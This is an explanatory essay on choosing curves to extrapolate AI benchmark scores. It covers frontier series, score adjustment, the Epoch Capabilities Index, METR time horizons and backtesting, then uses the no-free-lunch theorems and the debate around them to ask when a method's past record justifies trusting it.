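# Choosing an extrapolation method for AI benchmark scores: what past series can and cannot show

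## Benchmark progress series and the curves used to extend them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run AI models on it and record the share of tasks each model completes correctly. Forecasters fit a curve to these scores over time and extend it to estimate how later models will score. The estimate depends on the type of curve, because a straight line, an exponential and an S-shaped curve can all pass close to the existing scores and still be far apart a year later.

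One way to choose among the curves is to test them on many past series. The forecaster hides the later part of each series, predicts it with every candidate curve, and adopts the curve with the smallest errors. However, the no-free-lunch theorems, a group of mathematical results about prediction, imply that these test results can justify a choice only if the forecaster also assumes something about which series occur in the world.

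### How scores become a series

A benchmark progress series is a list of scores on one benchmark, or values of one capability measure, ordered by the models' release dates. Researchers must choose which day counts as a model's release date. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the day the developer first publicly announced the model. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 before they ran their tests, so they used the closest available substitute and plotted its result at GPT-3's release date. A model can also have several scores on the same benchmark, because developers let users set how long it works on a problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, uses the highest score.

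Forecasters usually want to know what the best available model can do, so they use a frontier series, which keeps only models that beat every earlier model. If five successive releases score 30%, 28%, 35%, 35% and 41%, the frontier series is 30%, 35%, 41%. The series can never fall, and one score that is too high by luck can exclude later models that are just as good. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this rule alongside three alternatives: keeping only the main numbered releases of three large developers, carrying the best score forward day by day, and drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off daily values. The last method helps avoid mistaking a burst of frequent releases for faster progress.

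A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. The ceiling is 100% at most, and lower if some of the answer keys are wrong. Epoch AI corrects for both with the formula

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

and sets negative results to zero. A raw 40% on the four-option test becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, turned out to have errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so the highest possible score there was about 57% and a raw 50% corresponds to 88% after adjustment. Anyone who extended the raw scores towards 100% was forecasting progress that the benchmark could not register.

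Scores near 0% or 100% do little to distinguish models. Epoch AI points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models bunch near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction. Scores therefore track progress only for a short period, and a forecaster who works with a single benchmark often has only a handful of useful data points.

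### The main trend families

A trend family is a type of curve with free parameters, which the forecaster estimates from the data. In the formulas below, *y* is the score or capability value, *t* is time, and the other letters are the parameters. Forecasters usually estimate them by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

| Family | Formula | What happens next if the trend holds |
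|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The score gains the same number of points every year, without limit. |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), with c > 0 | The yearly gain grows by a constant percentage. |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Growth is fastest at half the ceiling L, reached at date m, then slows, and the score levels off below L. |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Yearly gains keep growing, but by a shrinking percentage. |
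| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth becomes infinite at the finite date t₀. |
| Piecewise linear | y = a + bt until date T, then y = a + bT + c(t − T) | The rate since the last trend break continues, and no further break comes. |

Epoch AI fitted all of these curves except the logistic to measures that have no 100% ceiling. It also fitted a quadratic, a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for all other models.

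A forecast depends on both the type of curve and the scale on which the forecaster fits it. An exponential with *a* = 0 is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve is a straight line on the logit scale, where each score *y* becomes ln(y/(L − y)). An exponential fitted to values that are already logarithms is a double exponential in the original units, so "exponential growth" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which quantity is growing.

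Some families are also hard to tell apart early on. The left half of a logistic curve, for example, looks like an exponential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic to its own series. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences can produce very different ceilings when the data come only from the left side. This is less of a problem on an ordinary benchmark, because the forecaster can usually set the ceiling *L* at 100%, or at the highest score the error rate allows.

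An extrapolation method consists of a measure, its scale, a trend family, a fitting window (the range of dates the data come from) and a fitting rule. Two forecasters who both "extend the trend" may differ in any of these.

### Two measures without a 100% ceiling

To get a longer series, researchers have built measures that continue to rise after individual benchmarks saturate. A capability index estimates a single score per model from many benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

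score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

*C* is the model's capability. Each benchmark has two parameters, its difficulty *D* and its slope α. This is the two-parameter logistic formula of item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model that gets nearly everything right on the easy benchmarks can still be placed on the scale, because its results on harder ones distinguish it from other models.

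The units are arbitrary. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the continuously updated version, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and has no maximum. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

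The formula contains no dates, so it is compatible with any pattern of capability growth over time. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen roughly linearly, by about 0.55 of their units a year. If such a trend continues, scores on single benchmarks follow S-curves. Substituting C = c + rt into the formula gives a score of σ(α(c + rt − D)), a logistic curve in time with growth rate αr, which passes 50% when capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty. A linear forecast of the index can therefore be equivalent to a logistic forecast of one benchmark.

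To build their index, Ho and colleagues assumed that one number describes a model. But they found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the understanding of images.

The time horizon expresses capability in human working time instead. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues had people and AI models attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then fitted for each model

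probability of success = σ(β (log h − log t_task)).

Here t_task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took on the task, β sets how sharply success falls off with task length, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

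The horizon has no theoretical upper limit, but it can be measured only as far as there are tasks long enough to test it. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it used in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that November, presents METR's next round of measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this round added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Adding tasks can also change earlier estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the two figures were based on slightly different sets of models.

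Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the METR data and concluded that moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters disagree about which scale to extend.

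### One series, three forecasts

Suppose a benchmark's frontier scores at half-year intervals are 10%, 18%, 30% and 46%, and a forecaster wants to predict the score one year after the last point. If *t* counts half-years from the first score, the target date is *t* = 5. The forecaster fits a straight line by least squares on each of three scales.

On the raw scale, the line is y = 8 + 12t, which gives 68%. On the logit scale, with the ceiling at 100%, it is logit(y) = −2.197 + 0.678t, which gives 1.19, or 77% when converted back to a percentage. On the log scale, with *y* in percentage points, it is ln(y) = 2.342 + 0.509t. This fit grows by about 66% every half-year and gives 133%, which is above the maximum possible score of 100%.

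All three curves come within two percentage points of each of the four known scores, but their forecasts for one year ahead span 65 points. Smaller decisions also change the forecast. An exponential fitted directly to the percentages, without taking logarithms first, gives 121%. A straight line through only the last two scores gives 78%, which is closer to the logistic forecast than to the forecast from the line fitted to all four. The distance between the curves does not grow steadily with time. Two years after the last score, the line and the logistic curve nearly coincide, at 92% and 93%, and a few months later the line crosses 100%.

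The exponential's forecast of 133% is impossible, but the curve may still have been a good guide to the next few months. Ruling out 133% also doesn't help us choose between 68% and 77%.

### Scoring the methods on past data

A backtest fits a method to data up to a past date and scores its predictions against the data after that date. An expanding-window backtest repeats this, adding one observation to the fitting window each time. With the four scores above and a minimum window of two, this gives three predictions per method.

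| Scores used for the fit | Score to predict | Linear | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 18% | 30% | 26.0% | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| 10%, 18% | 46% | 34.0% | 46.1% | 58.3% |
| 10%, 18%, 30% | 46% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 52.6% |

The root mean square error (RMSE) summarizes each column in one number, the square root of the average squared error. For the linear method the errors are 4, 12 and 6.7 points, so the RMSE is √((16 + 144 + 44.4)/3), or 8.3 points. The RMSE is 8.2 points for the exponential method and 0.2 for the logistic. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the 12-point miss accounts for most of the linear method's total squared error. The logistic method's RMSE is much lower than the others because the invented scores lie almost exactly on a logistic curve.

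Backtesting on real data involves more decisions. Epoch AI set the earliest cut-off so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit, then computed errors for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month window as its main measure in advance, which guards against selecting the window that makes a preferred curve look best. Revised scores can also distort a backtest. Epoch AI refits the ECI to all its data together, so a model's value can change even when nobody has tested that model again. A backtest that uses today's values for 2024 models therefore uses information that no forecaster had in 2024.

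A cross-series comparison ranks methods by their backtest errors over many series, to choose a method for a new series or a later date. We can extend the example with two more invented benchmarks, one with scores of 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% and another with 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and run the same backtest on each.

| Scores in the series | RMSE, linear | RMSE, logistic | RMSE, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
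| 10%, 18%, 30%, 46% | 8.3 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Average | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

The logistic method has the lowest average RMSE, followed by the linear and then the exponential, but each method has the lowest error on one series. The logistic method leads on average because it is never far wrong. A forecaster who had collected only series in their early, low-scoring phase might well have ranked the exponential first. Averaging errors also requires a common unit, which percentage points, ECI points and logarithms of minutes lack. A comparison across these measures therefore has to divide each error by that of a simple reference forecast, or use only each method's rank within each series.

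Suppose a forecaster has compared extrapolation methods on every benchmark with a usable history and found one clearly ahead. A new benchmark then appears with four scores, and a decision depends on the fifth. Is the method's record on past benchmarks a reason to trust it on this one?

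## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a method's record on past benchmarks is not enough by itself to justify choosing it. Schaffer published a version of the result in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance", and Wolpert proved the general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Both averaged the error of a prediction method over every possible pattern of outcomes, weighting each pattern equally, and found that every method has the same average error.

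### A case small enough to count

Suppose a forecaster predicts, at the start of each of three years, whether progress on a benchmark will speed up or slow down that year. There are eight possible histories. A method is any rule that predicts the next year's outcome from the outcomes so far. It must cover seven situations (one before the first year, two before the second and four before the third). Each situation allows two predictions, so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

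Two methods are enough to show the pattern. Persistence predicts that each year will repeat the one before, and reversal predicts that each year will be the opposite of the one before. Both predict "faster" for the first year, because there is no earlier year to base a prediction on.

| History | Errors, persistence | Errors, reversal |
|---|---|---|
| faster, faster, faster | 0 | 2 |
| faster, faster, slower | 1 | 1 |
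| faster, slower, faster | 2 | 0 |
| faster, slower, slower | 1 | 1 |
| slower, faster, faster | 2 | 2 |
| slower, faster, slower | 3 | 1 |
| slower, slower, faster | 2 | 2 |
| slower, slower, slower | 1 | 3 |

Each column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same is true of the other 126 methods, because for any method, exactly one history produces each sequence of hits and misses. Consider the sequence hit, miss, hit. The method's first prediction is fixed, so the hit determines what happened in the first year. That outcome determines the second prediction, so the miss determines what happened in the second year, and the third year follows in the same way. The number of histories with *k* errors is therefore the number of ways to place *k* misses in three years, which is 1, 3, 3 and 1 for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

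*The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Schurz, 2019) gives this proof for any number of years. Over *n* years, a method makes *k* errors in n!/(k!(n − k)!) of the 2ⁿ possible histories. If all histories count equally, the number of errors has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin, so every method is wrong half the time on average. This holds whether or not the method is sensible, so it applies equally to a rule that extends the trend, a rule that predicts the opposite, and a rule that ignores the data and always answers "faster".

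### The theorem for supervised learning

Wolpert and Schaffer worked in supervised learning, where a method receives a training set of inputs with their correct labels and has to guess the labels of other inputs. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the simplest version with eight possible inputs, six of which are in the training set. If there are two possible labels, the remaining two inputs can be labeled in four ways. Whatever the method guesses, it gets both labels right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four cases, its error is 1/2, whatever the six known labels were.

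The full theorem also allows for chance, so that the same input can have different labels on different occasions. It can be written as

average of L_unseen(A, S) = 1/2,

where *A* is the method, *S* is the training set and L_unseen is the probability of a wrong label on an input outside *S*. The average runs over the training sets that could arise and over all the ways of assigning label probabilities. For each input separately, every probability between 0 and 1 has equal weight. There is no restriction on how often each input occurs.

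The theorems count only errors on unseen inputs, because otherwise a method that stores the training set and repeats it would beat one that doesn't, even if it were hopeless on anything new. Wolpert calls this off-training-set error. Most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, seen or unseen, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the two measures are often nearly equal. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common and fewer than a million examples, they differ on average by less than about one in a million. A forecaster loses nothing by counting only unseen inputs, since a future score is never in the data.

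### Choosing by track record is also a method

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, tests every candidate on it, and keeps the one with the smallest error. Backtesting applies the same idea to a series. Wolpert compared cross-validation with what he called anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the *largest* error. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each procedure is a fixed rule for turning data into predictions. That makes each one a learning method, so the theorem applies to both, and they perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions.

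Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, works through a small case with two candidates. One predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far, and the other predicts the less common one. If the outcome is always the same, cross-validation picks the first candidate and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is always wrong. But anti-cross-validation has an average error of 1/2 over all functions, so it must do better than a coin toss on some other functions. Leaving ties aside, cross-validation does worse than a coin toss on those functions, because the two candidates always make opposite predictions.

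Under equal weighting, a more elaborate rule does no better on average. Schurz describes a series that alternates between two outcomes, on which the rule of predicting the more common outcome fails. A rule that looks for repeating pairs predicts that series perfectly but fails completely on a series that repeats the block 1001. Schurz then defines a general rule that searches for repeating blocks up to a chosen length and follows the best one it finds, but its average success is still one half.

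*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) contains the most relevant example for a cross-series comparison. Two professors each design an algorithm for a series of problems, and Professor Smith's has usually done better than Professor Jones's. One observer expects Smith to keep winning, and another expects Jones to start winning. The two observers are right equally often, averaged over all possible assignments of winners to the remaining problems.

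We can replace the professors with extrapolation methods. Suppose the logistic method had a smaller error than the linear method on 18 of 20 past benchmarks. If every assignment of winners to benchmarks has equal weight, the logistic method wins on the 21st benchmark in half of the assignments that fit this record. The same would be true after 180 wins out of 200. Anyone who uses the record to predict the next winner must therefore reject the equal weighting. A forecaster who accepted it would have to regard the 18 wins as luck, although the probability of at least 18 heads in 20 fair coin tosses is only 0.02%.

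Wolpert argues that preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation depends on an assumption about which functions occur in the world, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down. He doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation. He writes that it is hard to produce a function on which it does better, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

### The match between a method and the world

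The theorem is a special case of a formula that also covers unequal weights. In the three-year example, a method's expected number of errors is

expected errors = Σ P(history) × errors(history),

where the sum runs over the eight histories. The probabilities describe the world, and the error counts are one column of the table above. A calculation of this form, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is called an inner product.

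Suppose each year has an 80% chance of repeating the previous one, and both outcomes are equally likely in the first year. The two histories without a change then have a probability of 32% each, the four with one change 8% each, and the two with two changes 2% each. Persistence makes 0.9 errors on average and reversal makes 2.1. If the chance of repeating is 20% instead, the two averages swap. If all eight histories are equally likely, both methods average 1.5 errors.

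Wolpert's general formula for supervised learning has the same structure. Written as a sum, the probability that a method has error *c* after data *d* is

P(c | d) = Σ P(g | d) · P(f | d) · M(f, g),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a true function *f* and a guess *g*. P(g | d) describes the method, that is, which guess it makes from the data. P(f | d) describes the world, that is, how probable each true function is given the same data. M records which pairs of truth and guess produce the error *c*. The designer of a method controls only P(g | d), so success depends on how well the method matches a distribution that the designer doesn't control and usually doesn't know.

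To answer the theorem, a forecaster therefore has to say which regularity the world has, for instance that growth rates tend to persist from one year to the next. Pointing out that the real world has regularities isn't enough, because the worlds with 80% and 20% repetition are both regular, yet opposite methods work better in them. Wolpert makes this point against critics who argue only that the true distribution is not uniform.

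### What changes when errors have sizes

Wolpert's strong theorem holds only for what he calls a homogeneous loss function, which means that whatever the method predicts, each size of error must be possible for the same number of outcomes. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, points out that only right-or-wrong scoring satisfies this. Under such scoring, which forecasters of benchmark scores don't use, forecasts of 47% and 90% are equally bad if the benchmark score turns out to be 46%.

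If the outcome is still yes or no but the forecast can be any number *p* between 0 and 1, all methods still have the same average error across all possible histories, provided error is the distance between forecast and outcome. That error is 1 − *p* for a yes and *p* for a no, and these add up to 1 for every *p*. This equality is weaker because methods can differ in how much their error varies from one history to another. Over ten years there are 1,024 possible histories, and a method that always predicts 0.5 has a ten-year average error of 0.5 in every one of them. A method that answers only yes or no gets all ten years right in one history, all ten wrong in another, and exactly five right in 252.

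On a benchmark the outcome is itself a number, and forecasters usually square the error. Here even the equality of averages fails. If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of

1/12 + (p − 1/2)².

This is about 0.083 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.243 for a forecast of 0.9. Schurz has only a weaker theorem for this case. Wolpert also acknowledged that some methods have a priori advantages, and wrote a companion paper on the subject, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

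The advantage doesn't help with choosing a trend, because it goes to forecasts near the middle of the range, whichever curve they come from. In the earlier example with scores of 10%, 18%, 30% and 46%, the straight line gave 68% for one year ahead and the logistic curve gave 77%. The line has the lower expected squared error, 0.116 compared with 0.156, only because 68% is closer to 50%. For the series 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, a straight line predicts a next score of 19% and an exponential predicts 32%, so the exponential has the lower expected error because its forecast is closer to 50%.

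The result also depends on the range of possible values. A frontier series can't fall, so after a score of 46% the next values must lie between 46% and 100%. If all values in that range are equally likely, the best forecast is 73%, and the logistic curve's 77% is slightly better than the line's 68%. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no upper limit, so no uniform distribution can cover their whole range. A forecaster who wanted to treat all outcomes as equally likely would first have to choose a limit.

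Backtests have some use under these assumptions. If scores are independent and uniform, a method that forecasts near the middle of the range will have smaller errors in the past and in the future, so choosing the method with the best record is better than choosing the one with the worst. But the backtest only identifies the method that hedges best. Past scores carry no information about the next one, so the best forecast is the same whether the series has been accelerating or levelling off.

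### The dispute over equal weighting

The most common objection to the theorems is that giving every possible sequence equal weight assumes the conclusion. Under that weighting, half of the possible continuations go one way and half the other however long the record is, so nobody could learn anything from it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform distribution as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Schurz adds that anyone who adopts this distribution for infinite sequences is certain in advance that no computer program could generate the sequence.

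Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that it describes the universe. He also argues that the result doesn't depend on it, because the methods still perform equally well on average if we average over all probability distributions (or priors) instead of over all functions. In the three-year example, each prior is one way to divide 100% of the probability among the eight histories. Some priors favour persistence and others favour reversal, and on average they balance. Wolpert (2020) proves this version for search problems, where an algorithm looks for the input with the best value, and Wolpert (2021) states it for learning.

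According to Schurz, the version with priors makes the same uniform assumption, but about priors instead of histories. If every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally likely for a single yes-or-no event, the average probability is 1/2, the same as if we had given yes and no equal weight from the start. Likewise, averaging evenly over all the ways to divide probability among eight histories gives each history 1/8. Wolpert's proof uses this step, relying on symmetry to show that every function has the same average probability. Schurz is right about the mathematics, and the version with priors adds no independent support. This does not affect Wolpert's demand that forecasters say which non-uniform distribution they are relying on.

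A forecaster can also treat all possibilities equally in more than one way. Suppose progress sped up in 8 of the last 10 years. If every history has equal weight, the probability of another speed-up is 50%. If instead every long-run frequency of speed-ups has equal weight, and all histories with the same number of speed-ups are equally likely, Laplace's rule gives the probability after *k* speed-ups in *n* years as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 9/12, or 75%. Wolpert objects to the second choice because statistical physics gives equal weight to patterns, as the first choice does, and does so very successfully. Schurz answers that he doesn't advocate equal weight for frequencies, and that a distribution found in physical systems doesn't settle what someone should believe before seeing any evidence. Neither choice is neutral, and in this example their forecasts differ by 25 percentage points.

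Wolpert notes that two methods can have equal averages even if one beats the other by a wide margin on a few functions and loses narrowly on many. He counts Schurz's argument for choosing methods by past success as an example. That argument rests on limits to how far a forecaster can fall behind the best method.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question why anyone should assign probabilities to possible worlds in this way. Wolpert argued in 1996 that the user of a method must show that the true distribution favours it. They reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform distribution, since his claim that all methods are equivalent depends on it, and that he has given no sufficient reason for it. They keep a weaker claim that needs no distribution. Any method that uses only the data performs badly in some situation where another such method performs well. This rules out a universal method, but it doesn't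 show that all methods are equally good.

### Theorems that use no average

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this weaker type for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A learner receives the sequence one digit at a time and predicts each next digit. In the simplest version, the learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is right.

No learner succeeds on every sequence. For any learner, we can build a sequence on which it fails by making each digit the opposite of what the learner predicts. We can then build a better learner that predicts this sequence for as long as the data match it, and follows the original learner as soon as they differ. The new learner succeeds everywhere the old one did and on this sequence too, but we can build another sequence on which it fails. Any learner can be improved in this way, so there is no best one.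 Every learner also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the first one fails. An example is a learner that always predicts the opposite of what the first one predicts.

Belot also compares how many sequences a learner succeeds on with how many it fails on. If a learner succeeds on a sequence, the digits up to its last error determine the rest, because every later digit matches the learner's prediction. There are only countably many finite strings of digits, so the learner succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

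If the learner may keep making errors, provided the share of its predictions that are wrong falls to zero, the successes and failures are both uncountable. The set of successes is still small in another sense, which mathematicians call meagre. Belot explains this with a game where two players take turns adding a finite string of digits to a sequence. The first player wants the finished sequence to belong to a certain set. If that set is meagre, the second player can always prevent this. In forecasting, an opponent who could add a stretch of data from time to time could always keep the learner from succeeding, whatever happened in between. Belot proves similar results for learners that give probabilities, and for the case where a computer program must be able to generate both the predictions and the sequence.

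These theorems avoid the dispute over uniform priors, but they are less relevant to practical forecasting. They concern success in the infinitely long run, while a benchmark may saturate after a few scores. They also count sequences without weighting them by probability. A countable set of sequences can have a probability of 100% if the world produces only simple ones. Since some learners succeed on every sequence that another learner does, and on others too, Belot's results do not support the claim that all methods are equivalent.

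### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods are designed to use both data and what the two call a model, which is usually a list of hypotheses that the user believes contains a good one. The theorems show that no such list can be right for every world, but we can still prove that a method makes good use of the list it is given.

Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data. In a cross-series comparison the hypotheses can be *m* extrapolation methods, each of which calls whether a series will speed up or slow down over the next year. The data are *n* past series. If all the series, including the new one, are independent draws from the same source, the expected error rate of the chosen method on the new series exceeds that of the best method on the list by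 at most

√(ln m / (2n)).

For six methods and 40 series, the limit is 15 percentage points, whatever the source is. A forecaster who picks the method with the *most* errors comes within the same distance of the worst method on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a similar bound for a simple form of cross-validation. They conclude that cross-validation has a justification, relative to the list of candidates and the sampling assumption, that anti-cross-validation lacks.

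This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem. If all functions have equal weight and there is enough data, we should expect every method on the list to be wrong about half the time. The best method is then barely better than the worst, so coming close to it doesn't help. The guarantee is useful only if the list contains a method that does clearly better than chance, which the forecaster has to assume or establish.

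Guarantees of this type hold the true function fixed and average over all the data sets it might have produced, but a forecaster has one known data set and an unknown function. Wolpert also argues that a forecaster cannot turn the guarantee into a statement about unseen cases, given the data in hand, without an assumption about which functions are probable. The bound still describes how well the procedure would do if the forecaster could repeat it with fresh series from the same source, and no comparable result favours picking the worst performer.

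Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the model needs its own justification, and that this leads back to earlier assumptions and eventually to the general problem of induction. But they point out that the assumptions in a particular inquiry are usually specific. For example, the case for a logistic curve on a single benchmark rests on a linear rise in capability and a fixed relation between capability and score, and a forecaster can check both against data. A forecaster can also check the sampling assumption, which benchmark series do not meet as stated. The same AI models produce the scores on many benchmarks, so the series are not independent, and a new benchmark may measure something the old ones did not.

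## When a method's past record is a reason to trust it

A track record helps in choosing a method only if past series are evidence about the new one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss two assumptions that Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguished in 2005. The weak assumption is that the process that supplies learning problems makes some more probable than others. The strong assumption is that we also know these probabilities, explicitly or implicitly, at least to a useful approximation.

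The weak assumption doesn't justify choosing a method by its past record, because it leaves open which problems are more probable. Wolpert accepts it too, writing that a non-uniform distribution is why some algorithms tend to do better in practice. The strong assumption is more than a forecaster needs, because anyone who knew how probable each type of series was could work out the best method without a backtest. A cross-series comparison relies on an assumption between these two, that the probabilities are unknown but past series carry information about them.

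*Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post about a talk by Provost, makes a practical case for trusting a method's past record. It argues that a method's average success on the problems we actually meet is what matters, and that we can learn what those problems are like only by experiment. But it warns that good results on the last 100 problems may mean nothing for the next one.

### One distribution of benchmarks

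The simplest way to connect past and future series is to assume that they all come from the same source. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, study a finite list of algorithms and a "meta-distribution" that generates tasks independently of one another. If the tasks are benchmark series, each extrapolation method *A* has an expected error

R(A) = Σ P(s) × error(A, s),

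where the sum runs over all possible series *s*. As the number of past series grows, the method's average backtest error approaches R(A), which is also its expected error on the next series. The method with the lowest average over a long enough record is therefore the best single choice for the next benchmark.

Liu and Guyon ask when recommending an algorithm can "defeat" the no-free-lunch theorem in the limiting case where the user knows the meta-distribution perfectly. Even this knowledge doesn't help if every method has the same expected error, as in the uniform case under right-or-wrong scoring. If the expected errors differ, the user can pick the method with the lowest. A user who can also tell in advance which type of series is coming may do better. In the three invented series of the first section, the logistic method had the lowest average RMSE, at 0.7 percentage points. Picking the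 best method for each series would have reduced the average to 0.07, but the user would need some feature, visible before the outcome, to distinguish the series that the line predicts better from those that the exponential predicts better.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws. Past and new series are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern of results. Suppose we record only whether the logistic or the linear method had the smaller error on each benchmark. Bruno de Finetti proved that if such a list could continue without limit, exchangeability amounts to treating each benchmark as a toss of the same coin, whose bias may be unknown, so every logistic win is evidence about that bias.

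Exchangeability alone doesn't make a past record a reason to trust a method. Giving equal weight to every pattern of winners is also an exchangeable assumption, but it amounts to certainty that the coin is fair, which is why 18 logistic wins in 20 left the probability of another at 50% in the previous section. If the forecaster instead starts by treating every bias as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives 19/22, or 86%. Even without that particular starting point, anyone who regards the series as exchangeable, has no initial preference between the two methods and isn't certain that the coin is fair should expect the method with more wins to be more likely to win the next time. This gives a reason to choose between Wolpert's two professors, but only because exchangeability excludes the belief that Smith's lead is about to end.

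Whether benchmarks are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows about them. If the past series all come from multiple-choice tests and the new benchmark consists of long programming projects, swapping the new series with a past one would change what the forecaster expects. The new series might still be exchangeable with those from other programming benchmarks, but each time the forecaster restricts the group this way, there are fewer series to learn from.

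Series can be exchangeable even if the same AI models produce their scores, because the order in which we list the benchmarks may not matter. But a shared cause limits what we can conclude from the record. If spending on AI rose unusually fast during the years the backtests cover, the rise may have favoured the exponential on every benchmark, and adding more benchmarks from the same years would not reveal this.

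### Four meanings of stationarity

Forecasters often link the past to the future by assuming stationarity, which means that some property of a process doesn't change over time. For benchmark progress, that property can be any of at least four.

| What stays the same | Does choosing by track record need it? |
|---|---|
| The level: scores fluctuate around a fixed value | No. Any benchmark with lasting progress violates it. |
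| The growth rate, on the raw, logit, log or some other scale | No. A method can keep its lead through changes in growth. |
| The ranking of methods over time | Yes, if the forecast is for a later date. |
| The kind of series: new ones resemble old ones | Yes, if the forecast is for a new benchmark. |

One method can remain more accurate than another even when the growth rate changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a capability index has the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 10, 14, 18, 19, 20 and 21 at half-year intervals. It gains 2 points per half-year at first, then 4, then 1. One method repeats the latest gain, and another fits a straight line to all the data so far. If the first prediction is for the fourth value, repeating the latest gain has an RMSE of 1.4 points and the line has one of 2.1. Repeating the latest gain is wrong only when the growth rate changes, while the line is still adjusting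 several releases later. If growth rates on other benchmarks change about as often and the scores contain little noise, we should expect the same method to be more accurate there, even though nobody can predict when the changes will happen.

If the scores were noisier or the trend broke less often, the line through all the data would predict better than an estimate from the last two scores, which one unusual result can easily throw off. Which method does better therefore depends on how frequent and how large the trend breaks are relative to the noise, so a method's past record is a reason to trust it only if these stay roughly the same.

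Constant growth within each series doesn't make a track record reliable either. A forecaster who had seen only series that double each time, like one in the first section, would choose the exponential and then do badly on a benchmark that gains 10 points each time. Both kinds of series grow at a constant rate, the first on a log scale and the second on a linear one.

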